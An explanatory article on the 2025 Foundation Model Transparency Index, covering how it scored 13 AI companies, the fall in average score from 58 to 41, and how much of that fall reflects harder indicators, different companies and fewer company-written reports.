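# The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and the decline in AI companies' transparency

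## What is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and how did the 2025 edition score companies?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main model and their own practices. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023, and new editions followed in May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest at 14 each.

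### What counts as transparency

Transparency here means public access to information about a company's model and practices. Information that a company shares only with its customers or a regulator earns no points. Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, even if those practices are bad. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a company that admits it does not pay its workers a living wage and still gets the point.

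The case for making such information public rests partly on the history of social media. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, argued that social media companies hid how they moderated content and shared user data, and that this contributed to serious harm, including the massacres of Rohingya in Myanmar and the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. They saw foundation models heading the same way. OpenAI, for instance, said in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute (the computing power used to train it) or how its dataset was built. Without such information, businesses cannot easily judge whether a model is safe to build on, researchers cannot rely on it for their studies, regulators do not know which questions to ask, and consumers have trouble learning a model's limits or seeking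 redress for harm.

Whether disclosure changes companies' behavior is less certain. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) conceded in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that companies often keep bad practices unless public pressure or government scrutiny follows, and that some firms try to appear open to deflect harder questions. A ranking also gives companies a reason to focus on raising their scores. But they also cite Kogen's 2022 study of a similar ranking, the Ranking Digital Rights index of technology companies. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

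Transparency and openness are different, though people often confuse them. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that others can download and run it. People cannot learn from those numbers how much computing power the training took, how the company assessed risks or who uses the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) therefore warns against assuming that a company with open weights is transparent about anything else. Releasing the weights earns one of the index's 100 points. In 2025, DeepSeek and Meta, which both publish their weights, scored 32 and 31, while Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72.

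### The 2023 and 2024 editions

For the first edition, the team gathered all the information itself by searching company websites and running a fixed set of Google searches for each of 10 companies. It then let the companies contest their draft scores, and eight did. The average score was 37 out of 100, and Meta scored highest with 54. For 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company met the requirement, so most of the standard was achievable.

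In 2024 the team kept the same indicators but asked companies to write the answers instead of searching for them itself. It made the change because a search can miss information, public documents often address an indicator only indirectly, and searching takes a lot of work. Of the 19 companies it contacted, 14 submitted a transparency report, a document answering all 100 indicators. The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85, earned by StarCoder, a model from the BigCode project, Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

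Much of that rise came from the reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model for 74 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in about half a year by disclosing more about Jurassic-2, a model the team had already scored in 2023.

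Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the 2024 method. Each company chose its flagship model, the only one the team scored, and could in principle have picked its best-documented one. The scorers were also generous, usually rounding half-points up. And because the team relied on the companies for answers, it could miss the kind of information its own searches had found in 2023, which qualified even though the companies had not thought it sufficient.

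### The 2025 indicators

The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. They still fall into three groups, ranging from what goes into building a model to how it is used.

| Group | Indicators | Subjects, with the number of indicators in each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition (12), data processing (3), data properties (5), compute (9), training methods (3), cost and organization (2) |
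| Model | 30 | Model information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), mitigations (5), release (8) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), model behavior policy (4), downstream mitigations (5), acceptable use policy (5), accountability (3) |

Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as the names of the company's five largest sources of licensed data and the water used in the final training run. Model indicators cover the model itself and its release. One of them is train-test overlap, which is how much of the material used to test a model also appeared in its training data. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization. Downstream indicators cover use and effects, such as the number of monthly users of the company's main products built on the model and whether the company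 has published a whistleblower policy.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged from the earlier editions. The team reworded, split or merged old indicators to produce another 36, and wrote 55 from scratch. Some of the new ones reflect changes in the technology, such as the use of synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and the protocols through which AI agents connect to other software. Others cover the company itself, including the organization chart of the staff who build the model.

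Many indicators also became harder to satisfy. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description," and a phrase as broad as "text generation" could count toward it. The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities that the company optimized during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behavior. Wan and colleagues say they tightened such indicators because they had been awarding points for disclosures that were of no use to anyone. They also require companies to publish the code and prompts for evaluations they describe as reproducible.

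The team asked for less in other areas. Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in earlier years, so the new indicators often cover only the five largest data sources, products or customers, and the scorers were lenient about how a company worked out its top five.

A company can now also earn a point for information it lacks, if it says so and names who holds the information. A developer that rents its computing power, for instance, may depend on the cloud provider for figures on energy use. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the obligation. This is fair to the company, and the public learns where to look next, but it also means that a company can earn a point without publishing the information itself. Writer received all five points for usage data in 2025, although no company published detailed statistics on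 how much people use its flagship model. The rule on missing information probably accounts for some of those points, since Writer stated that it lacks information from the businesses that deploy its models.

### How the team scored the companies

The team drafted the indicators between January and March 2025, then sent them to outside researchers and its five-member advisory board, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu. In late April it contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index's project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the response rate as 30%, down from 74% in 2024. The seven companies had four weeks and could request up to two more. They consulted the team on which model should count as their flagship as of May 2025.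 OpenAI's was o3 and Google's was Gemini 2.5.

Leaving out every company that declined would have excluded some of the industry's most important companies, so the team wrote reports for six of them. It chose Anthropic and xAI because their models were among the most advanced, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image generation. The team returned to the 2023 method for these six, searching company websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking team member handled documents that were not in English. Ten of the companies contacted received no score.

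Two members of the team independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. This agreement suggests that the written standards are clear enough for two trained people to apply in the same way, but it doesn't show that the indicators are the right ones or that they deserve equal weight.

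Every company, including the six that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week for a first reply. Many followed up with long email exchanges and video calls. Anthropic and DeepSeek took part at this stage even though they had not written reports. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and final scores were 9.71 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. A few changes came from the team applying its standards more evenly across companies, but most followed directly from the replies. The average gain is large relative to the average score of 41, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exchange.

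The team also has ties to some of the companies it scores. The Stanford center and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then, that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions, and that the partnerships did not affect the results. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports for all 13 companies, so anyone can check the disclosures behind the scores.

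### The AI search agent

For the six companies without reports of their own, the team ran a second, parallel search using an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The team built the agent on Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, one of the six companies. For each indicator, the agent received the definition, the criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to 10 web searches, limited to the company's own sites, and read any PDFs it found there. It returned the evidence, noted what was missing and suggested a score with reasons.

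Members of the team then compared the agent's findings with their own. On average, the agent found additional relevant information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on 8. It added information on more indicators than it missed for five of the six companies. For Alibaba, both counts were 16.

Its advantage was almost entirely downstream, where it added information on about 9 indicators per company. It added almost nothing upstream and missed about 3 indicators there. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts are usually in a few long technical documents that require close reading, while downstream facts are scattered across many pages.

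Human searchers mostly erred by missing relevant information. The agent did this too, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. The team therefore reviewed everything the agent found before adding it to the reports. People made all 1,300 scoring decisions without using the agent's suggested scores.

Some scores in the first edition, in 2023, may well have been too low because people did all the searching and could have missed relevant material. Klyman said that year that if the team's rigorous search did not find a piece of information, the company had not been transparent about it. Two years later, however, an agent found relevant material on about 13 indicators per company that a similar search by hand had missed. This evidence about the 2023 scores is indirect, because Anthropic was the only company searched both times,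 most of the indicators had changed, and extra material does not always earn a point.

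## What did the 2025 edition find?

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed less than half of the information the index covers. The average score was 40.69 and the median was 35. IBM scored 95, the highest in any of the three editions.

### Scores and ranking

| Rank | Company | Model scored | Score | Weights | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Open | Company |
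| 2 | Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| 3 | AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Open | Company |
| 4 | Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| 5 | Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| 6 | Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Closed | Company |
| 7 | OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| 8 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Open | Index team |
| 9 | Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Open | Company |
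| 10 | Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Open | Index team |
| 11 | Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| 12= | Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| 12= | xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Closed | Index team |

Wan and colleagues sort the companies into three clusters. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78 points, the seven companies from Anthropic down to Alibaba average 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. AI21 Labs is 20 points ahead of Anthropic, so the top cluster is clearly separate. The other two are closer, with 8 points between Alibaba and Mistral.

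Most of the companies building the most advanced models rank in the middle, and none is in the top cluster. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI rank fourth to seventh, and Meta is ninth, one point behind DeepSeek. xAI is tied for last with Midjourney.

### Results by topic

Companies disclosed least about how they build their models. On average they earned 27% of the upstream points, compared with 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most 3, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

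The table below covers the 15 topics that have at least four indicators.

| Topic | Average share of points earned | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 15% | 8 |
| Usage data | 25% | 6 |
| Compute | 26% | 4 |
| Impact | 29% | 4 |
| Data acquisition | 31% | 3 |
| Risks | 32% | 4 |
| Model mitigations | 37% | 4 |
| Model information | 38% | 6 |
| Model access | 40% | 3 |
| Capabilities | 40% | 1 |
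| Monitoring after release | 43% | 4 |
| Model behavior policy | 67% | 1 |
| Release | 69% | 0 |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 0 |
| Downstream mitigations | 75% | 1 |

Data properties was the lowest-scoring topic. It covers the size of the training data, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate it. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size. Companies scored somewhat higher on disclosing how they acquire data, but only IBM named the businesses that license data to it, although journalists have reported many such deals. Stanford HAI notes that IBM is also the only company that gives an outside auditor access to its training data.

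Nine companies named the provider of their computing power. For Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI, this was the only point they earned out of nine for compute, and it reveals little, since all four said they use their own hardware. Only IBM and Writer said how much computing power they used. Wan and colleagues add that the models that used the most, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, come from the companies that disclose the least about it.

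Ten of the 13 companies published none of the requested figures on energy, carbon emissions or water. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted the equivalent of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, which it counts as zero because it buys clean energy. Some companies instead publish the footprint of an average query. That figure leaves out training, and readers can't calculate the overall impact from it without knowing the total number of queries.

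Companies also disclosed little about what happens after they release a model. The impact indicators cover which products, businesses and governments use a model, and Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned none of these points. Anthropic did better than most on usage data, earning three of the five points. It has published findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the work tasks that people give to Claude.

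Scores were much higher for release and acceptable use policies. Every company publishes its terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and rules on who may use the model and for what. Companies benefit from publishing these documents. For example, terms of use help them defend themselves in court, and change logs help customers keep their software working. A high score on these topics is therefore weak evidence that a company is willing to disclose things that could embarrass it or help a rival.

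Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points on the indicators for basic model information. One of these indicators covers the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture, and a company must disclose all of them to earn the point. Some of the six publish part of this information, such as whether the model accepts images.

### Safety

Companies published more about what their models can do than about the harm they might cause. Of the 13 companies, all but Midjourney reported capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before releasing their models and published the results at release. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but five of those did not publish such results. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

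Evidence that safeguards work is even rarer. Eight companies described the measures they took during post-training to reduce risk. Wan and colleagues count three that published evaluations of how well those measures work, but only two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, provided actual evidence. The third, IBM, had not measured this. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company explained that its model could not take the relevant tests before post-training, so it had no baseline for comparison. The scorers accepted the explanation and awarded the point.

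IBM is the only company whose risk evaluation outsiders can reproduce. It used AttaQ, a public set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories, where 1 is best. It said it would hold back a model that averaged below 0.8. The seven categories include violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information, but none is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, two risks that appear in the sample answer the index team gave companies. IBM still earned the point because the index measures disclosure, not good practice, so a company with narrow tests can score well on safety.

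No company reported train-test overlap, the share of test material that also appeared in the training data. A developer can measure it by searching the training data for text that matches the test questions. The sample answer for this indicator reports overlaps of 1.6% to 9% on four tests. IBM reported that its model scored about 90% on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, but the company had not checked how many of the problems were in its training data. Part of that score may therefore be memorization. IBM said it would publish the overlap for its next generation of models, Granite 4.

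Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. Seven disclosed thresholds for deciding when a model is too risky to release. Eight described how they protect their model weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

### What IBM and Writer disclosed

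IBM's report shows how specific a good disclosure can be. It names the company's web crawler, its four suppliers of licensed data and the five models it used to generate synthetic data. IBM estimates that 40% of the documents it acquired for training were about finance and business, and 7% were code. It also reports that 26% of the model team works on safety.

IBM gives the calculations behind its environmental figures, so readers can check them. Training Granite 3.0 8B took 832,102 chip-hours. IBM multiplied that by each chip's power draw of 700 watts, and by 1.3 to cover cooling and other overhead, to get 757 megawatt-hours of electricity. It then used the average carbon intensity of US electricity to estimate emissions of 295 metric tons of carbon dioxide, and its own data center's water use to estimate that training used 2.1 million liters of water.

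IBM put the cost of the model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for experiments to find the best training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. IBM priced chip time at $2.25 an hour, so the estimate appears to leave out salaries and license fees.

Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives comparable figures for Palmyra X5. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, and operations are the individual calculations in its training.

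| | IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | Writer, Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 trillion tokens | 4 trillion tokens |
| Share in English | 80% (excluding code) | 82% |
| Operations in the final run | 5.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations including experiments | 5.3 × 10²⁴ (all Granite 3.0 models) | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost | $10 million | $7–8 million |
| Suppliers of licensed data | Four named | None named |

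Writer is open about quantities but not about sources. It did not name its public datasets, its crawler or its data suppliers.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development, which Wan and colleagues read as 80% for the final run and 20% for experiments. But by Writer's own count, the experiments took about 24 times as many operations as the final run. At IBM's reported chip speed and price, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $99 million. Differences in hardware and prices are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Writer had also given a much lower figure when it launched the model. Amazon's press release, *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025), put the training cost at "just $1 million in GPUs," although that figure may cover only part of the work.

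A smaller problem is that IBM reported 832,102 chip-hours but said that training took 120 days on 768 chips, which would come to about 2.2 million chip-hours if the chips ran continuously. The run may have had long interruptions or used fewer chips at times. The figures are also for Granite 3.0 8B, while the index lists Granite 3.3, a later update. Both companies received full marks for compute, but the points are for publishing a figure and explaining the method, which doesn't guarantee that the figure is right.

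At least a dozen of IBM's 95 points came from saying that it does not do something, lacks the data or cannot share it. Some of these statements are informative, such as that IBM does not train on its customers' prompts. Others give the public little information. For example, IBM earned three of its four usage-data points by saying that it has no access to data on how outsiders use its models. The five points it missed were for train-test overlap, reproducible tests of its safeguards, usage by country, its largest business customers and statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy.

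### Comparing groups of companies

Wan and colleagues compare the average scores of several kinds of company. With only 13 companies, one extreme score can create a difference between two groups' averages, so the table below shows each comparison recalculated without IBM. The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code that makers of general-purpose AI models can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

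| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Lead in points | Lead without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (5 companies): 50.0 | Closed weights (8): 34.9 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Business customers (4): 68.0 | All others (9): 28.6 | 39.4 | 30.4 |
| Code of Practice signatories (8): 45.0 | Non-signatories (5): 33.8 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| US headquarters (9): 43.0 | Elsewhere (4): 35.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrote their own report (7): 54.1 | Index team wrote it (6): 25.0 | 29.1 | 22.3 |

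Without IBM, the open-weight developers' average falls to 38.8, and most of their lead over closed developers disappears. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 80.5, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 29.7, which is below the average for closed developers.

The lead for Code of Practice signatories is just as fragile. Without IBM, it is about 4 points if xAI, which signed only part of the code, counts as a signatory, and about 11 if it doesn't. The code came out midway through scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed.

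The lead of companies that sell mainly to businesses over the rest holds up much better. Wan and colleagues put a company in the business group if it offers developers direct access to its model but has no consumer app on Google's app store. The four that qualify are IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon. All four also wrote their own reports, which could explain part of their lead. But Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote theirs too and average only 36, compared with 59 for the business group without IBM. Business customers may ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. Amazon doesn't fit this explanation well, since it scored 39, below Google and Anthropic.

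Companies that wrote their own reports also scored much higher than the others. A company can publish new information in its report, while the index team can only find what is already public. For 59% of the upstream indicators, every company that earned the point had written its own report. Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released code or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these points and the others 3.5, so both explanations are probably partly right.

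The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, all scored near the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored from 31 to 46, while the other eight companies scored from 14 to 95. Some members also disclose nearly the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, compared with about 51 if their points were distributed at random. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty program and its policy on deleting data. Amazon and Google matched on 82 indicators.

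Meta matched Alibaba, which is not in the forum, on 75 indicators, but it matched no other forum member on more than 68. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

Thirteen companies are too few to separate these explanations. IBM has open weights, sells to businesses, is based in the United States, signed the Code of Practice and wrote its own report, so it raises the average of the leading group in every row of the table. The 13 are also not a random sample of the industry, because the team picked prominent developers and Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined to take part.

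The results are better evidence about the companies. IBM, for instance, scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can satisfy nearly every indicator. It is less clear whether Google or OpenAI could do so without greater harm to their business, because the model IBM described is small and cost about $10 million to build.

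## Does the fall from 58 to 41 show that companies disclose less?

The fall is only partial evidence that companies disclose less. About 11 of the 17 points come from the index team scoring a different set of companies. The nine companies scored in both years lost about 6 points on average, but the team had also made many indicators harder to satisfy between the two editions. Still, several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, have stopped publishing specific facts that they disclosed in 2024.

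### The change in companies

Wan and colleagues caution that the 2024 and 2025 averages cover different companies, indicators, models and ways of gathering information. They do not calculate how much each difference contributed to the fall. The calculation below, which is not theirs, uses the published scores to separate out the effect of the change in companies.

| Step | Average before | Average after | Change |
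|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the five companies that left after 2024 | 57.9 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Replace the remaining nine companies' 2024 scores with their 2025 scores | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 49.2 | 40.7 | −8.5 |
| Total | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025. The five companies that left (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the group behind StarCoder) had averaged about 63 in 2024. The 14 companies scored that year had 811 points in total (an average of 57.93), and the nine that stayed had 498 of them, which leaves 313 for the five that left. Aleph Alpha and the StarCoder group were two of the three top scorers in 2024.

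The index had never scored the newcomers before, so their low scores are not evidence of a decline. The scores show that some prominent developers disclose very little, and including them probably makes the 2025 average more representative of the industry. They may be slightly too low, because the index team wrote all four companies' reports and because, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, some indicators may assume Western arrangements, for example in how a company works with its government.

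### Changes at the nine companies

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

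Most of these figures come from Wan and colleagues. AI21 Labs' 2024 score comes from *AI companies make progress on AI transparency*, a news article in The Decoder about that year's index.

The nine companies' scores fell by 6 points on average, but the changes varied widely. Seven scores fell, by an average of 14.6 points, while IBM's and Writer's rose. Without IBM, the average fell from 54.3 to 43.5, or almost 11 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 34 points in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Over the same period, the gap between Meta and IBM grew from 4 points to 64.

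Six companies have scores for all three years. Their average rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. On this measure the six are still more transparent than in 2023, even though the indicators are now harder. But AI21 Labs, Amazon and Anthropic account for nearly all of the gain. Google's score is 1 point higher than in 2023, OpenAI's is 13 lower and Meta's is 23 lower. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among the six in 2023 and now rank last and second to last.

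The 2023 scores came from the team's own searches, so part of the rise since then reflects companies supplying their own information. Anthropic is the exception, because the team compiled its information in both 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's score rose from 36 to 46, though the team had an AI search agent and more feedback from the company in 2025.

### Harder indicators and different report writers

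Capabilities is the clearest example of a tougher standard. Companies earned 89% of the points on this topic in 2024 and 40% in 2025, yet 12 of the 13 companies in 2025 published the results of capability tests. In 2024, the scorers assumed that outsiders could reproduce any result on a well-known public test. IBM earned the point just by using such tests, according to its transparency report, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). In 2025, a company had to publish its code and prompts, and only AI21 Labs and IBM did. The team also added the indicator on train-test overlap, which no company satisfied. The new standard therefore probably accounts for most of the fall in capabilities scores.

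The scorers also accepted some weak answers in 2024. When asked how much computation it had used, IBM answered "120+120 TFLOPs," and the scorers recorded 240 trillion operations and gave it the point. The 120 trillion is probably the number of operations each chip performed per second. At that speed, the 256 chips and 2,208 hours that IBM also reported would give about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about a billion times the recorded figure. The 2025 indicator also asks companies to explain how they measured the total, which makes such mistakes easier to catch.

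Other revisions made points easier to earn. Scores on impact, for example, rose from 15% to 29%. The old indicators required companies to disclose which market sectors and individuals the model affected, and no company satisfied them. The new ones require simpler facts, such as the five main products that use the model. The revision therefore raised some scores and lowered others, and Wan and colleagues do not estimate its overall effect.

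The nine indicators that did not change would give a cleaner comparison. Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers on them but do not report a combined score or list all nine. Someone could still calculate a score from the public 2025 reports and the Foundation Model Transparency Index's public data repository, which holds each company's 2024 score on every indicator. The result would be a rough guide, since it would rest on only 81 scores per year (nine companies on nine indicators).

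Every company wrote its own report in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Those seven averaged 54, so comparing only company-written reports would reduce the fall from 17 points to about 4.

That comparison overstates how much writing a report raises a company's score, because companies that agree to write one are probably more open to begin with. They scored higher even on the six indicators that depend on something inherently public, which a company cannot satisfy just by filling in a form.

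Of the nine companies in both editions, seven wrote their own reports both times. Their scores fell by only 1.9 points on average, although that figure again includes IBM's large gain. Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports, and their scores fell by an average of 21 points. Mistral, which lost all 15 of its upstream points, accounts for almost all of that drop.

Nearly half of Mistral's upstream loss may come from no longer getting credit for a single statement. The 2024 index had seven indicators on data labor, the work people do to create or label training data. Mistral was one of three companies that said they used no outside workers for this. Bommasani and colleagues found that the 14 companies averaged 50% on data labor, but only 36% without these three. The three must therefore have earned nearly all the available points. Mistral could not repeat the statement in a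 2025 report because it did not write one.

### What companies no longer disclose

The strongest evidence of a real decline is information that a company published about its 2024 model but not about its 2025 model. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens | No figure |
| AI21 Labs | 6 × 10²³ operations and 570–760 megawatt-hours of electricity for training | No figures |
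| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its computing provider | No provider named |
| OpenAI | How it detects misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans users | That the model can refuse some image requests |
| Meta | The kinds of harmful content its model should avoid | No list |
| Amazon | That it notifies customers of new versions and gives them time to switch | That it does not publish its versioning protocol, though it labels each model's lifecycle stage |
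| Mistral | Model weights | Weights withheld |

Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the instructions it gives people who create data. Wan and colleagues link such losses of transparency to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market.

Some of the examples are weaker than others. Meta used to say how many chips it trained on (16,000) and now gives only the chip type and the total time, 7.38 million chip-hours. Wan and colleagues also count this as a loss, but the total time is more useful for estimating how much computing power the training took. Mistral's two scores are for very different models. In 2024 the company chose to be scored on Mistral 7B, a small open model, while the 2025 score is for Mistral Medium 3, which is closed.

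A company can also disclose less without its score changing. AI21 Labs once listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, but now says it used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

Selected examples can show that companies withdrew information, but not how often they did. Compute is the best topic for testing this, because the index team changed its compute indicators relatively little. Stanford CRFM's 2023 scores by topic and the changes in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a later version of the 2024 paper, allow a comparison of the six companies in every edition.

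| Company | Compute points in 2023 (of 7) | 2024 (of 7) | 2025 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 6 |

The six companies earned fewer than half as many compute points in 2025 as in 2024, even though each could earn two more. The change in who wrote the reports cannot explain much of this drop, since every company except Anthropic wrote its own report in both years. Stricter scoring may explain some of it. AI21 Labs and Meta account for most of the drop, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon had already disclosed almost nothing about compute in 2024, so the drop is not evidence that every company became more secretive about it.

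Disclosure of training methods shows a similar pattern. Both editions use the same wording to assess whether a company discloses all the stages of development and the objective of each. In 2024, the indicator on objectives was among the 20 highest-scoring indicators. In 2025, only about half of the companies disclosed their stages and objectives.

IBM, by contrast, became more open. In 2024 it kept its model's weights private and scored no points for outside access to its training data. It now publishes the weights, and an outside auditor has access to the data.

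### The fall in participation

The number of company-written reports fell from 14 to 7, even though the team contacted more companies. The team invited at least 11 of the 14 companies that took part in 2024, and seven agreed. Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft did not write reports, and Stability AI did not reply. The remaining three may have fallen outside the 2025 rules, which excluded developers that are not companies or that had not released a foundation model that year. The team also invited companies that had not taken part in 2024, but none agreed to write a report.

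One company that declined to take part said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and in 2024 some developers told the index team they were taking part because customers had asked about their transparency.

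A company that declines to write a report may still disclose information. Anthropic, for example, discussed its scores with the index team at length, and Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before. But fewer reports probably mean less new information, because in 2024 every company that took part used the process to publish something that had not been public.

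### Objections to the index as a measure

Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing a policy on deleting user data counts as much as disclosing the computing power used in training. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring is a limitation. But the 2025 ranking does not depend much on how many indicators each topic has. Wan and colleagues publish each company's average across the 15 largest topics, which gives each of those topics equal weight. On that measure, the overall average is 42 instead of 41. Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI is no longer tied with Midjourney, but the order is otherwise the same.

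How the indicators are weighted matters more to readers who care about one subject. For example, OpenAI ranks seventh overall but ties with Anthropic for second place, behind IBM, on the 10 indicators for risks and model mitigations.

Another objection is that nobody audits what companies say. The team checks whether a company has disclosed something, and generally takes the content at face value. Bommasani and colleagues say they require explicit statements so that anyone can re-score a company in the same way. This makes the scoring easier to check, but it does not make the companies' figures more reliable, as IBM's 2024 compute figure shows. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also raises the possibility of using outside scorers, but team members still did all the scoring in 2025.

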